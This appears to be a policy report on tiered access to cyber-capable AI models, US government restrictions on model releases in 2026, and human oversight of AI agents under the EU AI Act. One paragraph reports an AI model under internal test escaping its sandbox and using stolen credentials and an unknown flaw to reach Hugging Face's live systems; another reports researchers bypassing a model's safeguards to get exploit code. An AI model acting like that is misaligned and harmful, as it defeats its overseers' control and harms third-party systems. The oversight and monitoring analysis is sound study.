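Company schemes differ in detail, but most fit somewhere on a ladder with five steps.

| Step | What the developer checks | What the user gains | Records | How access ends |
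|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | An account; sometimes payment or age | The model with all its filters | Ordinary account logs | The developer suspends the account |
| Verified account | A government ID, or the organisation's identity | Some newer or stronger models | Use tied to a name | The user fails a check or breaks the terms |
| Vetted professional | Employer, purpose and account security | Fewer refusals on security work; sometimes specialised models | Requests the developer keeps; sometimes the employer's log of staff use | The developer withdraws approval, or the employer removes the employee |
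| Selected partner | How many people depend on the organisation's software, and how well it protects itself | A model not on general sale | Use of the model, plus findings that partners share | The developer ends the programme or moves partners to another |
| Internal use only | Employment at the developer | Unreleased models | The developer's own monitoring | The developer removes the employee's access |

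Members of the public can use AI models for some security work, but how much depends on the company. Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". OpenAI lists code review, patching and planning for likely threats among the uses of its standard service.

Developers can use identity verification to tie an account to a name. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that organisations would have to prove their identity before using its latest models. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected this to mean a government photo ID and proof that the developer belonged to the organisation. Litan, an analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025), pointed out that such a check verifies the organisation, not each user.

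OpenAI now asks more of individuals who want fewer refusals on security work: a paid plan, a government ID check and a physical security key, which is a small device they must have with them to log in. The passkey on that device must be one that nobody can copy off it, so a passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. OpenAI presumably requires this because an ID check is of little use if somebody else can get into the account afterwards. A user who turns off the extra account security loses approval and has to verify again, with no guarantee of getting it back.

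Purpose is harder to check than identity. OpenAI asks applicants what defensive work they plan to do, and allows them to test only systems they own or have permission to test. Even after confirming that an applicant works for a bank, OpenAI can't easily establish that a server the applicant later probes belongs to the bank, so it has to rely on the applicant's promise and its own monitoring.

The Hugging Face attack also exposed a weakness in the last step. The attacker turned out to be an OpenAI model undergoing an internal test. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that the model escaped its sandbox, a sealed test environment, and reached Hugging Face's live systems by using stolen credentials and exploiting a previously unknown flaw. No one had directed it to do this. Access tiers limit who may use a model, but they do nothing to contain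 an agent that escapes the environment its users put it in.

### How the three programmes compare

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the partnership, explains that the company needed better safeguards before it could offer a model of this kind to everyone. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay.

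On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, based in more than 15 countries, to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing. It chose organisations whose software could cause catastrophic harm if attackers exploited it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Smaller security teams had a separate route, the Cyber Verification Program, which originally offered fewer refusals on Anthropic's less capable models. On 6 October the company combined the two schemes into one programme with three tiers. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), sets out who qualifies:

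- Defense Access covers work such as monitoring and malware analysis, and individuals may apply.
- Red Team Access covers penetration testing, in which testers simulate an attack, and only organisations may apply.
- Specialized Access is the tier to which Anthropic is moving the Glasswing partners.

All three tiers include Mythos 5.1, which was previously open only to certain vetted American organisations. Higher tiers block fewer requests but require stricter identity and security checks. Participants must let Anthropic retain their data. Some requests stay blocked in every tier. Cycode, a security company in the programme, gives ransomware and mass data theft as examples.

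OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber), has two tiers above the standard service. Blue is for jobs such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and individuals can apply if they are at least 18. Red is for advanced testing and research into new flaws, and only organisations can apply. Red members can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, but they need further approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber. Users of GPT-6 Cyber must connect from internet addresses that OpenAI has approved.

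OpenAI loosens the limits on GPT-6 Sol and some older models for Blue members, but not on its best models. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. The looser settings stay off until an administrator enables them and the approved user selects them. Approval covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't help a virologist whose questions trigger a biology filter. Anthropic also handles biology separately from cybersecurity.

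Google's access programme, Fairwind, opened on 2 September to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms, with more than 650 partners, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). Google checks each organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct. The organisation then decides which of its security staff may use the models, and it must track what they do. Google also bars partners from sharing or selling their access, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

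Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Carbon. On 28 October it gave the model to "a subset of cyber defenders" and planned to widen access through Fairwind, according to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). On 10 November, 13 days later, Google opened it to businesses, paying developers and anyone with a subscription starting at $100 a month, as Keverenge's *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026) reported. A cybersecurity version, "Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber", remains restricted. Google has offered it to Japanese government agencies, banks and infrastructure operators as an early-access product, according to Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*.

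"Limited release" can mean quite different things. With Carbon, defenders had less than two weeks before paying customers could use the general model. With Mythos, they had about nine weeks before Anthropic announced Fable 5, the public version. Eight months later, Anthropic still keeps the less restricted version for vetted users.

Vetting can also be quick. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) describes Claude blocking their work in the morning and Anthropic approving their application that afternoon. This speed helps defenders with urgent work, but a few hours leaves little time to check an applicant's background.

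### What a head start is worth

Developers justify access tiers mainly as a way to give defenders time. If defenders get a powerful model first, they can repair their software before attackers have anything comparable. Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, calls this an "adaptation window".

There is good evidence that early access helps find real software flaws. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. A separate search of open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse, used Mythos Preview and produced 6,202 possible flaws that the model rated high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these when Anthropic published an update. About 91% of those checked were genuine, and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

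Assessing and fixing the flaws is slow. In the same figures, about 4,450 of the reported flaws, nearly three-quarters, still awaited assessment. Once a flaw is confirmed, someone has to repair it and users have to install the repair. Anthropic wrote in June that checking and patching had become the bottleneck. In October, when it launched a programme to help infrastructure operators and open-source projects, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

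Vetting also makes users accountable. If a vetted user attacks someone, the developer knows the user's name and employer and may have the requests on file. Anthropic insists on retaining data for this reason. But retention makes these programmes awkward for the people they are meant to serve, because a company investigating a break-in may hold stolen passwords and customer records that it can't send to anyone. OpenAI handles retention separately from trusted access and lets some GPT-6 Cyber customers use the model without ordinary retention if they set up an alternative safety check.

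### Private gatekeepers

Under these programmes, a few companies decide who may use the best security tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power, with security firms now competing on access to models as well as on talent, data and infrastructure. The early Glasswing partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. A smaller rival without access had to compete against them with a weaker model.

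The developers who decide access also have a commercial stake. Anthropic sells a product that scans code for flaws, and Daybreak is itself a product line. Either company could have to judge an application from a competitor. This matters even without bad faith, because applicants can do little to find out why they were rejected.

 OpenAI tells users that its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

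Anthropic has partly accepted this objection. In April it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be best placed to do such work in the medium term. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* that Anthropic was still reviewing applications itself in August. The obvious alternative is for the government to decide who gets access, which the US government tried in June with the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol and export controls on Anthropic's models.

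### Small firms and other countries

When it expanded Glasswing in June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had them at the time. The October tiers widened access, but small defenders still face limits. If someone broke into the furniture shop's website, the shop's web developer could apply for Daybreak Blue as an individual, with an ID and a security key. For Daybreak Red, the shop itself would have to apply, and OpenAI might well have more urgent applicants.

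Access also depends on location, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. Roytburg reported that Pakistan warned at the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Access does extend beyond the United States, but an American company, Anthropic, chose who received it. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly joined the June expansion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

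Developers' main answer is to share the models' benefits more widely than the models themselves. Anthropic offers open-source projects free security scans, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help such projects. Google has put $36 million into 35 clinics that support American hospitals, schools and local utilities. A small firm that uses repaired open-source software benefits without applying for anything, but it gets no help with code it wrote itself or with a break-in already under way.

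### Stolen and resold access

A vetted account is valuable to a criminal because its filters are looser. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to adopt phishing-resistant logins by 15 December 2026 and to stop using API keys, the strings of characters that programs use to log in. Anyone who copies an API key can usually use it. All three developers allow approved organisations to use their access only for their own work, and OpenAI forbids members to resell Daybreak or build it into a product for customers.

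These rules make theft harder, but a dishonest employee can pass every login check. OpenAI also found a fault in its verification process, removed the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company's checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and presents them as an addition to its other safeguards.

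### Models that no tier covers

A developer can close an account, but it can't take back a model that people have downloaded. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, that is, between December 2026 and June 2027, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Open models are already widely used. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in August, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*.

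Banning foreign open models would not solve this problem, because an attacker who has already downloaded the weights has little reason to obey a ban. It could also hurt defenders. In an interview carried by 国际在线's *视频* (2026), Delangue said an American ban on Chinese models would directly weaken defenders, because his company had to keep work on sensitive data on its own machines. He said his team had used a version of the Chinese model that the American company Nvidia had adapted and redistributed.

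Anthropic and Google treat the spread of capable models as a reason for access tiers, since a head start matters most to defenders if everyone will eventually have the same tools. This argument holds only for software that someone patches before those tools are widely available. A hospital that still hasn't installed a patch when a comparable open model appears gains no safety from a vetted partner having found the flaw six months earlier. It may even be worse off, because attackers can study the published patch to locate the flaw.

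## When does a government decide who gets access?

A government can restrict access to an AI model by using a legal power, or by making a request that the developer doesn't feel free to refuse. The US government did both in June 2026. Congress had not passed a law on releasing AI models, and President Trump had just signed an order stating that it did not create a licensing requirement.

### From voluntary tests to an executive order

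The government's role began with testing. On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release. It had signed similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and had since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what the model can do and not just how well it refuses. CAISI did not announce any power to delay or block a release.

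Trump planned to sign an order on AI security later that month, but he called off the ceremony at the last minute after several technology executives reportedly objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. On 2 June, Trump signed a version that shortened the period to 30 days, according to a comparison of the two texts by BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm.

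Under section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to set the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies. They may then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model next. Because the government's access comes before the partners', a developer that follows every step could wait well over a month before releasing the model to the public.

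Section 3 ends by disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials can't cite section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but it doesn't stop them from using other powers, and section 5 preserves any authority agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days later.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers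 within hours.

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

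Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor and already known. It later gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. If those results are right, taking Fable 5 offline took very little away from attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government gave the company only verbal evidence at the time. Anthropic also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses.

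### How export law can reach a hosted model

American export rules cover technology as well as goods. The Commerce Department normally changes them through a public process, but it can also send an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Commerce has used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented because it covered foreigners everywhere.

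Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Commerce had cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology and a regulation on military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The order, however, applied to people from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out this mismatch, then addresses the harder question of whether anybody had exported anything.

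Exporting usually means sending something abroad, but under the "deemed export" rule it also includes releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question and gets an answer, the Commerce Department could say that one of three things has been exported.

- **The weights.** They are the clearest example of technology, but they stay on the developer's servers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, notes that a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them, some of whom might be needed to fix the fault.
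- **The answers.** Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. But Commerce's letter named the two models and made no mention of particular answers.
- **Access itself.** This theory would justify the whole order, but it is the hardest to fit to the rules. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside them, and it explained in 2016 that "potential access" to technology does not amount to releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short.

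The best argument for treating access as an export is that it allows distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A foreign laboratory could copy some of Fable 5's abilities this way without seeing its weights. In response, the Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs.

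Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible, though he wrote before the letter became public. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter's text, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that access to a hosted model is not a release. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may not rule on that argument until the department sends another such letter.

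### Why a ban on foreigners cut off everyone

The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka pointed out that Anthropic didn't collect its users' nationality. The company also had no reliable way to check it on a Friday evening. It couldn't use location instead, because an internet address can suggest that someone is in Boston but doesn't show whether they are American.

The problem is worse when people use a model through another company's product. If the furniture shop's chatbot ran on Fable 5, its visitors would have no account with Anthropic, which would see only the shop's requests. The shop wouldn't know their nationality either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses to check internal tools and automated agents too, because a program may pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model without anyone noticing.

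Chamberlain Hrdlicka argued that fewer people would have lost access if Anthropic had collected this information. That is probably right, but the company would have had to record the citizenship of a very large number of people in case the government issued such an order. Shops and other deployers would have had to do the same for their users.

### How Anthropic's models returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic shut it off. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5, including for partners abroad.

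Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

1. to provide early access to its most capable models and their safeguards for testing;
2. to report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly;
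3. to give staff and computing power to joint research;
4. to help develop a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, though Anthropic presented these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

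### GPT-5.6 and the permission that officially wasn't

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

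OpenAI began the preview on 26 June. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says it had told the government which partners were taking part. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to approve customers first. The difference matters because a company can share a list of customers without giving anyone a veto over it. Most of the reporting describes approval. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the "long-term default", partly because it kept the best tools from people defending computer systems.

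CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after a 13-day preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026).

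### An unpublished framework and a smaller Gold Eagle

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the administration announced that it had finished on time, but it did not disclose the framework's contents or say when companies would start using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies under review, had reportedly read a draft and suggested changes in late July. Their customers and smaller competitors could not read the finished version.

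Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration before it met AI companies on 4 August. As Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*, reported, they asked:

- what standards officials use to judge that a model threatens national security;
- what legal authority supports export-control orders;
- which agencies decide;
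- what recourse companies have;
- how officials will avoid cutting off American customers, allies and foreign employees who pose no real risk.

The public record covers some of this. Commerce's letter cited legal authorities, though doubtful ones. The order has the NSA decide which models are covered, but Commerce restricted Anthropic's, and two White House offices approached OpenAI. The order offers little on standards or recourse. The benchmark is classified, and section 5 rules out any new right that a company could enforce in court.

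The senators also warned that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that price and the freedom to adapt open models mattered more, though he agreed that the administration's unpredictability made things worse.

The same order created a clearinghouse for software flaws, known as Gold Eagle. Officials were to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and help distribute repairs. This work has delayed the defenders who already have early access. On 14 August the government's cybersecurity agency reduced the clearinghouse's role to sorting reports, removing duplicates and passing them to an existing platform, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). Critics had doubted that the people handling the reports could keep up with the number AI would produce,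 and worried that a single collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

### Is it licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now sets the standards for the strongest models, decides who gets them early and determines when the public may have them. It concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that after the directive against Anthropic, other developers could no longer treat a government request as optional. OpenAI accepted one two weeks after the directive.

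The order's text and the events of that summer give different answers to most of the questions one would ask about a licensing system.

| Question | Under the June order | What happened in June and July |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer get permission before release? | No | Anthropic launched without a licence; OpenAI waited at the government's request |
| Who sets the standard? | The NSA, with a classified benchmark | Commerce and White House officials, case by case |
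| Who chooses the first users? | The developer and the government together | The government approved a group for Mythos 5; OpenAI shared its list |
| What happens if the developer goes ahead anyway? | The order sets no penalty | Commerce restricted Fable 5 three days after launch |
| Can the developer appeal? | The order creates no right to | Anthropic negotiated |

Some of the evidence counts against the think tank's view. Anthropic let officials test Fable 5's safeguards but launched the model without the formal approval that a real licensing system would have required. Axios' source said that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's models went offline, so OpenAI's cooperation wasn't simply a reaction to the directive.

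The administration's claim that no permission exists is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement that his department had worked to approve Fable 5. The directive was also literally a licensing requirement, because Anthropic needed a licence to give foreigners access. The White House official cited the June order as a bar on mandatory licensing, but section 3 of the order rules out creating such a system only under that section.

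"Licensing" is therefore a fair description of how the government treated two companies' strongest models that summer, but it suggests more order than there was. A licensing office normally applies published criteria to every applicant, but Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to place similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the approach a "shadow AI policy" of individual interventions without clear rules, which seems more accurate. This approach is also harder on companies than licensing, because a developer can't prepare for a test whose criteria it doesn't know.

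A legally weak order can still be an effective threat. Anthropic might have won in court, but its models could have stayed offline while the case continued. Bove reported that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use, which led some observers to suspect that officials had singled it out.

The Center for American Progress worries that secret rules could allow favouritism. In its hypothetical examples, an administration gives the Republican Party's national committee early access to a model and refuses it to the Democrats, or holds back one company's release to help a rival. Some conservatives have a similar worry about the next administration. The Blaze's *After fierce debate, Trump opts for federal controls in AI development* (2026) says the June order gives the government no power to block a model,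 but warns that the left could later use the precedent to suppress models in the name of fighting misinformation.

People disagree less about whether a government should ever be able to stop a release. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute. Senator Mark Warner, one of the five who signed the August letter, has proposed replacing voluntary access with a compulsory NSA review backed by penalties.

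### Who tests the models?

Any such process would need testers whom both companies and the public trust. CAISI has since become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, adopting Trump's preferred term for AI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now acting director.

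In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Their offices are the two that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre was already working informally with the White House, and that its officials had been asked to report to a White House office. ABC News carried the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

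Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress its findings. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. When it tested Fable 5's safeguards in June, the public learned of the favourable verdict from Anthropic. By contrast, when US government researchers crash-test vehicles, they publish the results.

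An office that reports to the people negotiating with developers is under pressure, and might go easy on a company the White House favours or find fault with one that has refused a request.

### Talk of limits in China

Companies that turn to Chinese models to avoid sudden American restrictions could face similar restrictions from Beijing. Bresnick told Gioino in August that there were early signs that Chinese officials were debating whether to block foreign users from the most advanced models. China has already cut off rare-earth exports and restricted access to its market to pressure other countries.

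A Chinese cut-off would probably hurt more slowly than the American directive did. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because customers reached it over the internet, but a foreign company that had downloaded a Chinese open model could keep running it. As Bresnick pointed out, the company might lose access to the next version.

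## What does it take to keep an AI system under human control?

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its models for every customer within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter, so people can stop a hosted model quickly once they decide to. But shutting a model off is a crude form of human control, and politicians who promise to keep AI under human control usually seem to mean control that also works while the system is running.

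### Approving, watching and stopping

A person can approve each action before the system takes it, or watch the system work and intervene when something looks wrong. Engineers often call the approver a human "in the loop" and the watcher a human "on the loop", though companies use both phrases loosely. In a third arrangement, nobody looks at individual actions, but someone can shut the whole system down.

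The furniture shop could run its refund agent under any of these arrangements, and each makes different demands on its staff.

| What the person needs | To approve each refund | To watch the agent | To stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The order, the returns policy and the customer's own messages | A live record of refunds, with alerts for odd ones | A sign that something is badly wrong |
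| Time | Enough to read the case before the money moves | Enough to act before losses grow | Enough to reach the switch |
| Competence | Knowing the returns policy | Knowing what normal refunds look like | Knowing what else will stop working |
| Authority | Permission to refuse, even with a backlog | Permission to pause the agent without asking | Permission to close a service that earns money |
| A working stop | A payment system that waits for approval | A pause that takes effect at once | A switch that reaches every running copy and that the agent can't disable |

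Human approval often fails because it becomes a habit. An employee who has approved 300 correct refunds in a row will probably approve the next one without reading it. Approval also fails when the screen shows only the agent's summary, because an agent that has misread the returns policy will also describe the case wrongly. The Doctors Not AI Act, which four members of the US Congress introduced in September 2026, is meant to guard against such failures in health insurance. It would let insurers use AI to process claims, but a licensed professional would have to make any denial based on medical necessity, after independently reviewing the patient's circumstances, as Faegre Drinker describes it. Without the requirement for independent review, a doctor could just sign what the software recommends.

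Human monitoring fails when an AI system acts faster than a person can notice a problem. If an AI agent issues a refund every two seconds and a manager takes ten minutes to notice a problem, 300 refunds have already gone out.

Stopping the agent doesn't bring that money back. A manager may also hesitate to use the switch if the shop no longer employs anyone who can handle refunds by hand. And a developer can't switch off an open-weight model that someone else has downloaded.

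### Article 14, step by step

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) contains the most detailed legal definition of human oversight. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who can have a loan. The furniture shop's chatbot probably isn't high-risk. The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it.

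The first of the article's five paragraphs requires providers to design high-risk systems, with a suitable interface, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

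The fourth paragraph lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
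- intervene, or halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

The safe state matters in services that people depend on. If a system that ranks emergency calls stops without warning, ambulances may go to the wrong place, so dispatchers need a way to carry on without it.

The fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users.

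Article 14 is mostly about monitoring AI systems and being able to stop them. Outside biometric identification, it does not generally require a person to approve each decision. It covers in some detail the information overseers need and their ability to stop the system, and Article 26 adds that deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The articles give much less attention to how much time overseers have. Neither limits how many decisions one person may oversee, so a deployer could in principle assign thousands a day to a well-trained employee with a stop button.

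### Fifty thousand actions a day

Suppose an agent service takes 50,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check one. A reviewer who works for eight hours without a break can check 960. Checking every action would take 53 reviewers. If software picks out the riskiest 2%, or 1,000 actions, two reviewers are enough.

The company will prefer two. But the second figure depends on the software that picks the 2%. Suppose 50 of the day's actions are harmful and reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful actions they see.

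| What the reviewers check | Reviewers needed | Harmful actions they see | Harmful actions they catch | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 53 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 1,000 actions, from software that finds 90% of the harmful ones | 2 | 45 | 36 | 14 |
| 1,000 actions, from software that finds half of the harmful ones | 2 | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| 1,000 actions at random | 2 | 1 | about 1 | about 49 |

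Two reviewers do nearly as well as 53 if the software that selects actions for them to review is good. If it is mediocre, 30 of the 50 harmful actions get through, and the reviewers won't notice 25 of those because they never see them. The software is a classifier, like the filters on requests and answers, and makes the same kinds of error. A company that advertises human review of risky actions therefore relies on a technical guardrail to decide which actions people see.

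The two reviewers could check 1,920 actions between them, which leaves time for 920 drawn at random from the 49,000 that the software let pass. If the software finds only half of the harmful actions, these random checks would cover roughly 14 harmful actions a month, enough to show the company that its software has a problem.

These staffing figures assume that actions arrive evenly during office hours. If the agent works at night and must wait for approval, the company needs night shifts or its customers wait until morning. Many companies would instead let the agent act and have reviewers check afterwards, when they can find mistakes but not prevent them.

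### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

The 80% in the example may be too high. Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, and in their experiments people often miss errors they would have caught without a machine's help.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flying task. Some of them had a computer aid that pointed out events needing a response. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes missed an event that was visible on the gauges. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without it.

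Automation bias affects experts too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans on a standard scale of suspicion. Each scan had a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, and the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82% and 46%, but still misgraded more than half of the scans with wrong suggestions.

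Harmful actions by an agent are also hard for reviewers to catch because nearly everything they check is fine. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that most of these misses disappeared if people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many came from pressing the wrong key too quickly. But when Wolfe and colleagues made the task harder that year, the effect remained even though people could correct their answers. In the invented agent service, 0.1% of actions are harmful. Software that picks the riskiest 2% for review raises the harmful share in the reviewers' queue to as much as 4.5%, so it may also help them stay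 alert.

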